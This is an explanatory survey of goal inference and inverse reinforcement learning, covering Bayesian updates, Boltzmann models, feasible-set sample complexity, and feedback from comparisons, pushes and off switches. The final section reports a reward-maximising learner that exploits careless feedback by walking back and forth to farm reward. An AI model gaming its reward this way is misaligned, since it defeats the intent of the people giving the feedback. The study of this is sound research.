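# Inferring a human's goal from feedback, and how assumptions about the human's helpfulness change learning time

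## What goal inference is and how learning time is counted

Goal inference is the task of working out what a human wants from what the human does, says, approves or corrects. It arises when someone builds a machine to act on a person's behalf but cannot specify its goal exactly in advance. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys the kinds of evidence researchers have tried: demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two ways of doing it, a push on a robot's arm, turning the robot off, and even the state of a room, since shoes lined up at the entrance are evidence that someone arranged them. "Agent" here means the learner, whether it is a robot or a piece of software.

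All of this evidence is ambiguous, and how much an agent can infer from it depends on what the agent assumes about the human. Someone who is deliberately teaching can convey more in one gesture than someone going about their own business, and someone who wants the agent to fail may convey nothing true. So the time it takes to learn a goal differs for each kind of human.

### From feedback to a posterior

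For example, an agent might have to fetch an object from a storeroom of 16 without knowing which one the human wants. Mathematically, the goal is an unknown parameter θ that determines the reward for every outcome. Here θ has 16 possible values, one for each object the human might want, and the agent earns 1 for bringing the wanted object and 0 for any other. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible goal before it sees any evidence. If it has no reason to favor any object, it gives each a probability of 1/16.

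Then the human gives some feedback. To learn from it the agent needs a human model, an assumption about how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible goal. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(θ | feedback) = P(feedback | θ) × P(θ) / P(feedback)

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all the goals, and is there only to make the new probabilities add up to one. These probabilities are the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next piece of feedback.

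Suppose the agent asks whether the object is among numbers 1 to 8, the human replies "yes", and the agent assumes that this human answers such questions correctly 90% of the time. The numerator is 0.9 × 1/16 = 0.05625 for each of objects 1 to 8 and 0.1 × 1/16 = 0.00625 for each of objects 9 to 16. The sixteen numerators add up to 0.5, and dividing each by that sum gives a posterior of 0.1125 for each of the first eight objects and 0.0125 for each of the other eight. The first eight objects now together have a 90% probability of including the right one.

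The same "yes" has a different meaning under a different model of the human. If the human never errs, objects 1 to 8 get 1/8 each and the rest drop to zero. If the human always lies, objects 9 to 16 get 1/8 each. The agent learns as much from this lie as from an honest answer, provided it knows the human is lying. If the human says "yes" to everything, the posterior equals the prior, so the agent learns nothing.

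### Behaviour as evidence

Much of the evidence about a human's goal comes from watching them act over time. The usual mathematical description of such activity is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) presents it in a standard form. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the human's position in the storeroom. The human takes an action, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each state carries a reward. For each step a reward is delayed, it counts γ times as much, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward.

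The most important quantity for inference is Q_θ(s, a), the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, when the goal is θ. For example, suppose eight of the objects are on a shelf two steps to the human's left, eight are on a shelf two steps to the right, and the human fetches the wanted object themselves. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the first step, as 0.9 on the second, and as 0.729 on the fourth. If the object is on the left, a step to the left has a Q of 0.9. A step to the right has a Q of 0.729, because the human must turn round and reaches the object only on the fourth step.

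An agent that watches the human take one step can now ask how probable that step was under each goal. The commonest answer is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q_θ(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing the expression for an action by its sum over all available actions gives that action's probability. The parameter β sets how reliably the human chooses good actions. At β = 0 the human acts at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the human takes a best action approaches 1. In the storeroom, a human whose object is on the left steps left with probability 0.85 when β is 10, but only 0.54 when β is 1, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. A single step therefore gives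 noisy evidence, without anyone having to ask the human, about whether the object is in the left or right half.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combined this likelihood with a prior over rewards and applied Bayes' rule to whole sequences of actions. They had to assume that the human is trying to maximise total reward rather than exploring, and that the human's policy does not change over time or in response to what happened earlier. Under those assumptions, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. We can call such a human literal, meaning that they pursue the goal, exactly or with noise, and pay no attention to what the agent learns.

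Jeon and colleagues extended the model from actions to nearly any kind of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and translate each option into something the robot might do, which has a reward. For example, they treat switching a robot off as a choice between the robot stopping and carrying on, and the human who presses the switch probably prefers that it stop. They acknowledge that the agent often has to guess what the options were, and that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. They also justify the exponential form by showing that it is the distribution that assumes the least (the one with maximum entropy) for a human whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average.

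The Boltzmann form remains the default, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the standard model of an expert's actions. Its weakness is that researchers often set β by hand. In *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan proposes that the agent infer β along with θ. If the human looks too erratic to be pursuing any goal on the agent's list, the estimate of β falls, and the agent draws weaker conclusions from everything it observes. A low β can therefore mean that the model is wrong rather than that the human is careless.

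### Four ways to count

If the human answers yes-or-no questions honestly, the agent in the storeroom can identify the right object out of 16 in four rounds. It asks whether the object is among the first eight, then keeps halving the remaining group, so the number of candidates falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. No strategy can guarantee success in three rounds, because three answers can form only eight different patterns. In general, the number of rounds needed for N equally likely goals is log₂ N, rounded up.

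Suppose the agent instead guesses by bringing one object at a time, and the human says only "no" when it is wrong. Each rejection removes one candidate, so the agent may need 15 rejections to identify the answer by elimination. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves the general version: with 2ⁿ candidates that share nothing, a learner restricted to such guesses may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them. If the human chose the object at random beforehand, the agent gets 7.5 rejections on average, and the worst case is still 15.

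A little more help in each rejection greatly reduces the number of wrong guesses. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, study a human who responds to a wrong guess with a randomly chosen point of disagreement. In the storeroom there are only two such points, the object the agent brought and the object the human wanted. The rejection therefore reveals the wanted object half the time, and the agent can expect at most about two wrong guesses, however many objects there are.

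All these figures are sample complexities, meaning the number of observations or interactions the agent needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. The required probability matters once the human can err. If each of the four halving answers is right with probability 0.9, all four are right only 66% of the time, so an agent that wants to be 95% sure must ask more questions. Tolerating some inaccuracy can reduce the number needed. Angluin contrasts exact identification with a looser criterion due to Leslie Valiant, in which the learner sees randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its final answer must disagree with the truth on at most a fraction ε of future examples. For Angluin's 2ⁿ candidates, the number of examples needed under this criterion grows only in proportion to n, because a right candidate that never appeared in the learner's examples will seldom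 appear in future ones.

The second measure is the mistake bound, the largest number of mistakes the agent can make. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, analysed a simple strategy in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far and goes with the majority. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the surviving hypotheses, so N hypotheses allow at most log₂ N mistakes. The true number is often lower. Suppose someone holds up the storeroom's objects one after another, and the agent must say whether the human wants each one. The agent says "no" every time, because that is the answer under most of the surviving hypotheses. Its only mistake is on the wanted object, and from that mistake it learns the goal. Learning which of the same 16 goals the human has can therefore take four questions, 15 rejections or one mistake, depending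 on the form of the task and on what one counts. As Littlestone points out, a mistake bound does not specify when mistakes occur, so the one mistake may come on the first day or after a thousand days without error.

Regret, the third measure, is the total value lost compared with acting on the true goal from the start. It weighs mistakes by their size and accumulates for as long as the agent acts. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the sum, over all rounds, of the best option's average reward minus that of the option chosen. The paper also shows how much regret depends on the human. Suppose a human asks for an object every morning, naming the wanted one 40% of the time and each of 15 others by mistake 4% of the time. An agent that obeys each request brings the wrong object on 600 mornings in a thousand. By the paper's formula, an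 agent that brings whichever object the human has requested most often so far will bring the wrong one at most about 80 times on average, no matter how many years this continues. By contrast, when a learner works alone and must find the best option by trying them all, its expected regret keeps growing, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

One can also measure regret for the human and the agent as a pair. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) compare the pair's joint reward with the reward that the best pair of policies in hindsight would have received, so a human who signals badly adds to the regret.

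The last measure is identification, which means learning the goal itself. It is the most demanding of the four, and an agent can act well without it. If the storeroom agent can carry a tray of four objects and the human minds only whether the right one is on it, two halving questions are enough, and the agent never learns which of the four it was. Amin and colleagues give a stronger example, in which the task never changes. The human demonstrates it once, and the agent acts optimally from then on by copying the demonstration. But many goals would have produced the same demonstration, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Someone who always takes the red cup from the same hook may want that cup, any red cup, or whatever hangs nearest the door. If the hooks were rearranged, these goals could call for different cups.

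Ramachandran and Amir therefore treat learning the reward and learning to act as separate tasks. For learning to act, they prove that the agent minimises its expected loss by averaging the reward over the posterior and acting optimally for that average. In the storeroom, this means bringing the most probable object.

### Human models, from most to least trusted

The human models in this literature form a rough order, according to how much good will and competence the agent takes for granted.

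1. A teaching, or pedagogic, human chooses behaviour partly to inform the agent about the goal. If pointing is allowed, such a human ends the storeroom problem in one round. When the agent knows this and both sides want the same outcome, the two are playing a cooperative game.
2. A literal human without noise pursues the goal faultlessly and leaves the agent to draw its own conclusions.
3. A noisy human does the same with random slips, usually of the Boltzmann kind. Each slip is independent of the last, so more data washes them out.
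4. A human who is still learning does not yet know what he or she wants. Chan and colleagues have in mind someone trying out ways to arrange a desk, whose early choices are experiments and whose errors can feed on themselves, since people do not discover the merits of an arrangement they never tried.
5. A human may be wrong in at most C rounds, in any way at all. The agent knows the budget C and nothing about where the errors fall, so they may come at the worst possible moment.
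6. An adversarial human chooses behaviour or feedback to delay or mislead the agent.

The order reflects trust in the human, which does not always match how much information the human's feedback provides. A consistent liar ranks lowest, but an agent that has worked out that the human is lying can learn as much from them as from an honest human.

The literature also uses "adversarial" for situations in which the human is perfectly honest. Amin and colleagues let "nature" pick the tasks as unhelpfully as it can, but the human's demonstrations stay truthful and optimal. Littlestone's adversary picks the examples and their order, but the learner always hears the correct answer afterwards. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow the human's preferences to change from round to round, and distinguish a sequence of preferences fixed in advance from one that an adversary chooses in response to earlier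 rounds. The human cooperates in both cases. These results cover unfavorable circumstances and are not guarantees against a human who lies.

Angluin's worst case is closer to a truly adversarial human. The opponent in her proof does not choose a goal in advance. It rejects each guess until only one object remains, and that object becomes the goal. Every answer it gave is true of that object, but the agent still goes through 15 rejections. A human who is free to lie can do worse by rejecting the right object too, which leaves the agent with no object that fits the feedback.

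## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring the goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's goal by searching for a reward that would explain their behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that collects it. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), the problem goes back to Kalman's 1964 work on "inverse optimal control". Ng and Russell (2000) brought it to Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

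In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) explain why copying a human driver's moves without inferring the goal fails on a highway. Traffic is different each time, so repeating the same steering doesn't work, but the driver's goal of keeping a safe distance still applies.

Standard IRL treats the human as literal, neither helping the agent to understand nor getting in its way.

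### From actions to constraints on the reward

The agent starts with every part of the Markov decision process except the reward, and it records which action the human takes in each state. If the human acts optimally, each chosen action must be worth at least as much as every other action available in that state. Each rejected action therefore gives one inequality, and any reward that satisfies all the inequalities is a possible goal.

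Ng and Russell put these inequalities into a single formula for rewards that depend only on the state. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and call the action that the human takes in each state a₁. The matrix P₁ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under a₁, and Pₐ holds the same for some other action a. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the formula from the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For a human who keeps to a₁ this is V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The human's choice is optimal if a₁ leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as those a leads to. That means P₁V ≥ PₐV, or

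(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

A three-state example shows what this leaves open. Suppose a left shelf, a doorway and a right shelf stand in a row. At each moment the human steps left or right, and a step into the wall at either end leaves them where they are. The human always steps left, so they stay at the left shelf once they reach it. Let x, y and z be the rewards for each moment spent at the left shelf, in the doorway and at the right shelf, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The total discounted reward is then 10x starting from the left shelf, y + 9x from the doorway, and z + 0.9y + 8.1x from the right shelf.

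At the left shelf, staying must be at least as good as stepping back to the doorway, so 10x ≥ y + 9x, which simplifies to x ≥ y. At the right shelf, leaving must be at least as good as staying for another moment, so z ≤ 0.9x + 0.1y. A third inequality, from the choice in the doorway, follows from these two. All the rewards below satisfy all three.

| Left shelf, doorway, right shelf | What such a human cares about | What they would do if the left shelf were closed |
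|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Being at the left shelf | Anything |
| 0, 0, −1 | Staying away from the right shelf | Stay in the doorway |
| 1, 0, 0.9 | Being at either shelf, with a slight preference for the left | Go to the right shelf |
| 1, 1, 1 | Nothing in particular, as every place is equally good | Anything |
| 0, 0, 0 | Nothing at all | Anything |

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour in any task, because anything an indifferent person does is optimal for them. The behaviour here does rule out some goals. For example, someone who wanted to be in the doorway would have turned back from the left shelf. But about 32% of the rewards with x, y and z between −1 and 1 still fit.

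More data will not reduce that share. A single walk that begins at the right shelf already shows all three of the human's choices, so more walks only repeat the same inequalities. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) makes the general point that even infinitely many demonstrations leave the reward undetermined. The agent has to see the human in a different task to get new inequalities.

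When the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, one can write down every compatible reward explicitly. Metelli and co-authors found the general form in 2021, and Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use it in a version equivalent to this:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. V can assign any number to each state. The penalty ζ is zero for actions the human takes and can be any non-negative number for the rest. (If the human always took the worst action, the penalties would be negative.) With S states, A actions and one action taken in each state, there are S free values and S(A − 1) free penalties, which makes SA free numbers in total. The reward also has SA numbers, so optimal behaviour does not determine any part of it exactly, and shows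 only that none of the penalties is negative.

### Ways of choosing among compatible rewards

An agent that has to act needs a way to choose one reward, or at least to weigh the candidates. Ng and Russell break the tie by choosing the reward under which the human's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also subtract a penalty, with an adjustable coefficient λ, that pushes most states' rewards to zero. In the three-state example, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the rule gives (1, −1, −1) when λ is below 1.8, (1, 0, −1) when it is between 1.8 and 2, (1, 0, 0) when it is between 2 and 3.8, and (0, 0, 0) when it is above 3.8. The human's behaviour is the same in every case, so the inferred reward depends on a number that the designer chose. The rule also assumes that the human never makes a mistake.

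**Feature matching.** Abbeel and Ng avoid the choice by not trying to identify the reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit something, but that the agent does not know the weights. A policy's feature expectations are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. For the walk from the right shelf, with one feature per place, they are 8.1 for the left shelf, 0.9 for the doorway and 1 for the right shelf. Since a policy's value is the weighted sum of these totals, two policies with the same totals have the same value whatever the weights are. An agent that matches the human's totals to within ε therefore does nearly as well as the human on the true goal, without knowing what that goal is.

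To find such a policy, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the human outperforms all the agent's policies so far by the largest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give the human a margin above ε. The agent has to estimate the human's totals from demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the following number m is enough:

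m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ)

The bound on the number of demonstrations does not depend on the number of states. Halving ε quadruples the bound, and doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles it.

The bound is very loose. For Abbeel and Ng's experiment on a 128 by 128 grid, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations to get within 10% of the largest possible total reward with 95% probability. In practice, a few demonstrations were enough to come close to the human's performance. In a driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five. One was a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible, for which the algorithm learned a positive weight on collisions.

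Feature matching requires only that the human is trying to maximise the reward, even if they fail. But the guarantee is relative to the human's own performance, so an agent that learns from a poor driver may well drive poorly. Abbeel and Ng also say that the learned weights may not be the human's, which matters if the agent has to use them in a new situation.

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL method keeps every candidate reward function and weights each by its posterior probability. It assumes the human is Boltzmann-rational and follows a fixed policy.

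Allowing for noise removes the special status of zero reward. A person with zero reward everywhere would step left and right equally often, so the three leftward choices on the walk from the right shelf would have probability 1/8. With reward (1, 0, 0) and β = 2, their probability is 0.69. This single walk therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 5.5 towards (1, 0, 0) over zero reward.

Mistakes are informative too, because a Boltzmann-rational person makes a mistake more often when it loses them little reward. A person who never errs gives no indication of how bad the alternatives are. With unlimited data and a known β, the agent could work out every penalty ζ from how often the human takes each action. It still could not work out V, because changing V raises or lowers the worth of all the actions in a state by the same amount, which leaves the human's probabilities unchanged. Researchers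 call this kind of change "shaping". If two rewards differ only by shaping, the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays the same as in the prior, however many demonstrations the agent sees. The agent therefore cannot tell whether the human values being at the shelf or each step towards it, and the difference can matter as soon as someone moves the shelf. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fixes in advance which of the equivalent rewards the agent should estimate, then bounds the error for that one.

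**Maximum-entropy IRL** (Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey, 2008) combines feature matching with a model of noise. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as the human's demonstrations. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages. When actions have predictable results, a path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. To fit the reward weights, the agent raises the weight of any feature that the human collects more of than the model predicts and lowers the weight of any that the human collects less of.

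Maximum-entropy IRL models the human as choosing among whole paths, which differs slightly from a Boltzmann choice at each step. Suppose three routes lead to a goal after a first step to the left, one leads there after a first step to the right, and all four have the same total reward. Maximum-entropy IRL makes the four routes equally likely, so the human goes left 75% of the time. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, both first steps have the same Q, so the human goes left half the time. An agent that assumes the wrong model will infer a preference between the first steps, even though they differ only in the number of routes that follow.

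Newer work describes the maximum-entropy human as "soft-optimal", someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how quickly an agent can learn to predict such a person when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The gap between the predicted and actual distributions of paths, beyond what the best reward of that form would leave, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees shrank only as 1/√n, so cutting the gap to a tenth now takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. The paper gives a similar rate for the squared error in the weights, and proves that no method can do essentially better when the environment is deterministic and the model of the human is right. But this error measures differences in the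 weights by how much they affect behaviour, so the faster rate does not help the agent choose between rewards that produce the same behaviour.

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. Zeng (*Aligning Human and AI Systems*, 2025) fits a reward to demonstrations of good responses by maximum likelihood, then trains the model on that reward.

### How many samples the whole set takes

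Since 2021, several groups have studied how much data an agent needs to estimate the set of all rewards compatible with the observed behaviour, usually called the feasible set. They leave the choice among these rewards to whoever uses the set, who can make it later using other evidence or a tie-breaking rule.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the central result. The task lasts H steps. The agent may try any action in any state at any step and see where it leads. Its estimate is accurate to ε if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε in every entry, and the other way round. To achieve this with probability 1 − δ, any method needs, on the hardest tasks, a number of samples of the order of

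(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H². A simple method that samples every state, action and step equally often matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of actions therefore doubles the number of samples needed, and halving ε quadruples it. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight in the H³ case. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples it once S is much larger than log(1/δ). Greater certainty requires relatively few extra samples, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

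The formula shows how the number of samples needed grows, but it is a poor predictor of the actual number. For a task with 10 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the constants in the paper give a lower bound of about 12,600 samples, while the guarantee for the simple method requires several billion.

These samples are also mostly not demonstrations. The main theorems assume that the agent already knows what the human does in every state and needs the samples to learn how the world responds to actions. In one of the hard cases in the proof, almost every action from a certain state leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, but one action makes the first outcome slightly more likely. The human never takes that action, which is evidence that they don't strongly prefer the first outcome. But the agent can use this evidence only after trying the actions often enough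 to discover which one is different.

Earlier bounds were smaller because they covered easier problems. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) proved the first lower bound, on the order of S log S demonstrations, for picking one reward from a finite list in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For an agent that has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot experiment, *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) cites an upper bound of order H⁴S²C\*/ε², where C\* grows as the recordings cover the relevant situations less well.

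Metelli and colleagues show that considering only simple rewards to save samples can backfire. Suppose the human chooses an action that leads to outcome 1 with probability 50.1%, and otherwise to outcome 2, over an even gamble between the two. If rewards depend only on the state, the human must like outcome 1 at least as much as outcome 2. An agent that estimates the probability at 49.9% will conclude the reverse. The error in the set of rewards stays large however small the error in the probability becomes. Rewards that can depend on the action avoid this problem, because the agent can attribute the choice to a slight preference for the action itself.

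A common way to handle a task with too many states is to describe each state and action by d features and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in them. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even then, learning the feasible set takes a number of observations of the human proportional to the number of states, even if the agent can ask what the human would do in any state. For a task with a continuum of states, no finite number of observations is enough.

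They avoid this problem by replacing the strict test with a graded one. The non-compatibility of a reward is how far the human's behaviour would fall short of optimal if that reward were the goal. Suppose someone values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1, and so always eats the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake makes this behaviour suboptimal by 0.01. A reward that assigns −1 to both the muffin and the cake, and 1 to the soup, makes it suboptimal by 2. The strict test rejects both rewards, although the first is nearly right.

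To measure non-compatibility, the agent uses the demonstrations to estimate how much the human earns under the proposed reward. It then subtracts this from the most anyone could earn, which it estimates by exploring. Because the agent checks one reward at a time, it never has to describe the whole set. The bounds no longer depend on the number of states, as the last row of this table shows.

| What the agent learns | Demonstrations | Exploration |
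|---|---|---|
| A policy about as good as the human's (Abbeel and Ng) | k log(k/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²) | None, as the transitions are known |
| The whole feasible set (Metelli and colleagues) | None, as the human's policy is known | H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| The non-compatibility of any reward (Lazzati and colleagues) | H³SA log(1/δ) / ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| The same, in a linear task with d features | H³d log(1/δ) / ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

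The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Exploration is measured in single samples in the second row and in whole episodes in the last two.

The graded test, like the strict one, can miss large errors about options the person never chooses. Someone who eats a muffin every day provides no evidence about how they would choose between cake and soup. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup. This person hates the soup, so the reward is badly wrong, but its non-compatibility is also just 0.01.

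### Adding people of known skill

Within a single task, an agent can shrink the set of possible goals by also watching people who share the goal but pursue it less well. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team, which can observe test drivers and beginners as well as its professionals. They assume that the agent observes one optimal human and several others, and that it knows, for each of the others, a limit ξ on how much less total reward they get than the optimal human from any starting point.

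In the three-state example, suppose a second person always steps right, and the agent knows that they lose at most 0.9 by doing so. From the doorway, the first person collects y + 9x and the second y + 9z. The difference, 9(x − z), is at most 0.9, so the two shelves differ in reward by at most 0.1. This excludes a human who cares only about the left shelf and one who only wants to avoid the right. It also excludes the reward (1, 0, 0.9), because the second person would lose 1.71 by walking from the left shelf to the right. Zero reward everywhere remains possible, as it always does, and so do rewards such as (1, 0.95, 0.95), in which the places hardly differ.

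In general, the optimal human's behaviour sets no upper limit on the penalties ζ. The extra people add one, but only for actions that a less skilled person takes and the optimal human does not. The limit is low when ξ is small and the less skilled person takes the action often. Someone who behaves exactly like the optimal human adds no limit, and neither does someone who might be arbitrarily bad. The most useful person behaves visibly differently from the optimal human but does almost as well.

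The price is more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that the problem is never easier than with the optimal human alone, which in their setting takes of the order of SA(S + log(1/δ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²) samples. They also find tasks that require at least about

q² S log(1/δ) / (ε² π_min)

samples, where π_min reflects how rarely the less skilled people take some of their actions, and q is the largest ξ divided by π_min. This second bound applies when q is below 1. If someone takes an action only one time in a hundred, the agent needs many observations to learn how often they take it, and the ceiling on that action's penalty depends on the frequency. When q is at most 1, sampling everything equally often is again as good as any method, up to logarithmic factors.

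Often none of the demonstrators is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study what an agent can still infer in that case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The agent keeps only the reward functions under which each person's loss stays within a limit declared for that person. Adding a person can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new person's limit is smaller than the share of time they spend on untried state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already tried. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs and a newcomer spends 40% of the time on others, the set is certain to shrink if the newcomer's limit is below 0.02, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1.

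With enough varied demonstrators, the set of rewards can come arbitrarily close to the set that an optimal human's behaviour would have given, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues also prove that, even when the data nearly determine the optimal human's set, maximum-entropy IRL and methods that rank the demonstrators can return a reward under which that human's behaviour is suboptimal by a fixed amount. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

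However, the agent must know how good each demonstrator is. If it is told that a demonstrator's loss is at most 0.02 when the loss is really 0.05, it may discard the true goal. Later demonstrations can't bring that goal back, because they can only remove goals from the set.

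## Learning from approval, correction and comparison

A human who cannot demonstrate a task can still react to what the agent does. They can choose between two of its plans, push its arm, switch it off, praise it or say nothing. In the model of feedback by Jeon and colleagues, each of these reactions is a choice from a set of options C, and a rule ψ, the "grounding", translates each option into something the agent would do. The Boltzmann probability of option c under goal θ is then

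P(c | θ) = exp(β r_θ(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r_θ(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C, and r_θ is the reward under goal θ.

Suppose a robot has to carry a tray across a room with a rug in the middle. The human either cares only about speed or also wants the rug kept clean, and the robot initially gives each goal a 50% probability. β is 2 throughout, and the rewards are as follows.

| What the robot does | Reward if only speed matters | Reward if the rug matters |
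|---|---|---|
| Crosses the rug | 1 | −1 |
| Cuts across a corner of the rug | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Goes round the rug | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stops before the rug | 0 | 0 |

### A comparison, a push and an off switch

In a comparison, the options are the two plans the agent shows the human. Suppose the agent offers to cross the rug or go round it, and the human picks going round. Someone who cares about the rug would make that choice 95% of the time, and someone who cares only about speed would make it 27% of the time. The agent's probability that the human cares about the rug therefore rises from 50% to 78%.

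When β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes as the standard model of human preferences between two responses from a language model. The probability of preferring one response depends only on how much more reward it has than the other. A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so the agent can't learn from comparisons whether either response is good in absolute terms. It also can't learn how much the human values what two plans have in common. Both routes here reach the far side of the room, so the human's choice doesn't show how much they care about the tray arriving.

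A push is harder to interpret because the human chose it from options that nobody listed. Jeon and colleagues translate a push into a whole new path, which passes through the point where the human moved the robot. It keeps the original start and end and otherwise stays as close to the original path as possible. Suppose the robot is heading across the rug, and a small push would make it cross only a corner of the rug while a large one would send it around. The probability that the rug matters rises to 81% after a large push but falls to 36% after a small one, because someone who cared about the rug would probably have pushed harder.

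But the agent could also treat the small push as a comparison between the new path and the old one, which Jeon and colleagues call an improvement. The probability that the rug matters then rises to 68%. The same push can be evidence for or against the same goal, depending on whether the agent thinks the human could have pushed further. If the human could not reach any further, comparison is the right interpretation.

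If the person switches the robot off instead of letting it cross the rug, the probability that the rug matters rises to 88%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison, because someone in a hurry would lose 1 by stopping the robot but only 0.5 by choosing the longer route. However, switching the robot off does not show what it should do instead.

If each piece of feedback depends only on the goal, the agent can multiply the probabilities. Given both the comparison and the press, the probability that the rug matters is 96%. Jeon and colleagues add that the person also chooses which kind of feedback to give. Someone who presses the switch when they could have nudged the robot probably thinks a nudge would not have been enough.

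An example with a robot arm shows how different kinds of feedback combine. The arm must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table, and the agent starts with 1,371 candidate goals. A designer supplies a reward that works in two training scenes, then improves one motion and answers one comparison. Every goal still consistent with this feedback produces the right motion in those two scenes and in two new ones. The example assumes a human who never errs and uses scenes its authors picked, so it shows that this little feedback can be enough, but not how much an agent would usually need.

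They also ran an experiment in grid worlds, in which the agent chose whichever question would eliminate the most candidate goals. Demonstrations were the better choice at first, but they soon stopped adding much. Comparisons then became more useful for separating the remaining goals.

### What praise and silence mean

Jeon and colleagues point out that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. The simplest way to learn from this feedback, which is to treat praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and maximize the total, therefore misinterprets it. In their model, praise means that the human prefers what the robot did to what the human expected, and punishment means the reverse.

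Suppose the human cares about the rug and the robot cuts across its corner. If the human expected the robot to cross the whole rug, they praise it with probability 0.82. Once they expect it to go around, they praise the same path with probability 0.18. An agent that treated praise as a fixed score would conclude that the human's goal had changed.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman, Littman and Austerweil, 2019) tested whether people use feedback as reinforcement or as communication. The two accounts make different predictions because a learner that only maximises reward can exploit careless feedback. If it gets +1 for each step towards a door and −0.5 for each step back, it can walk back and forth indefinitely and gain 0.5 per round trip. A human who thinks of feedback as reinforcement should avoid creating such loops, while one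 who uses praise to communicate that a step was right has no reason to. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly favoured the communicative use, and their feedback could create these loops.

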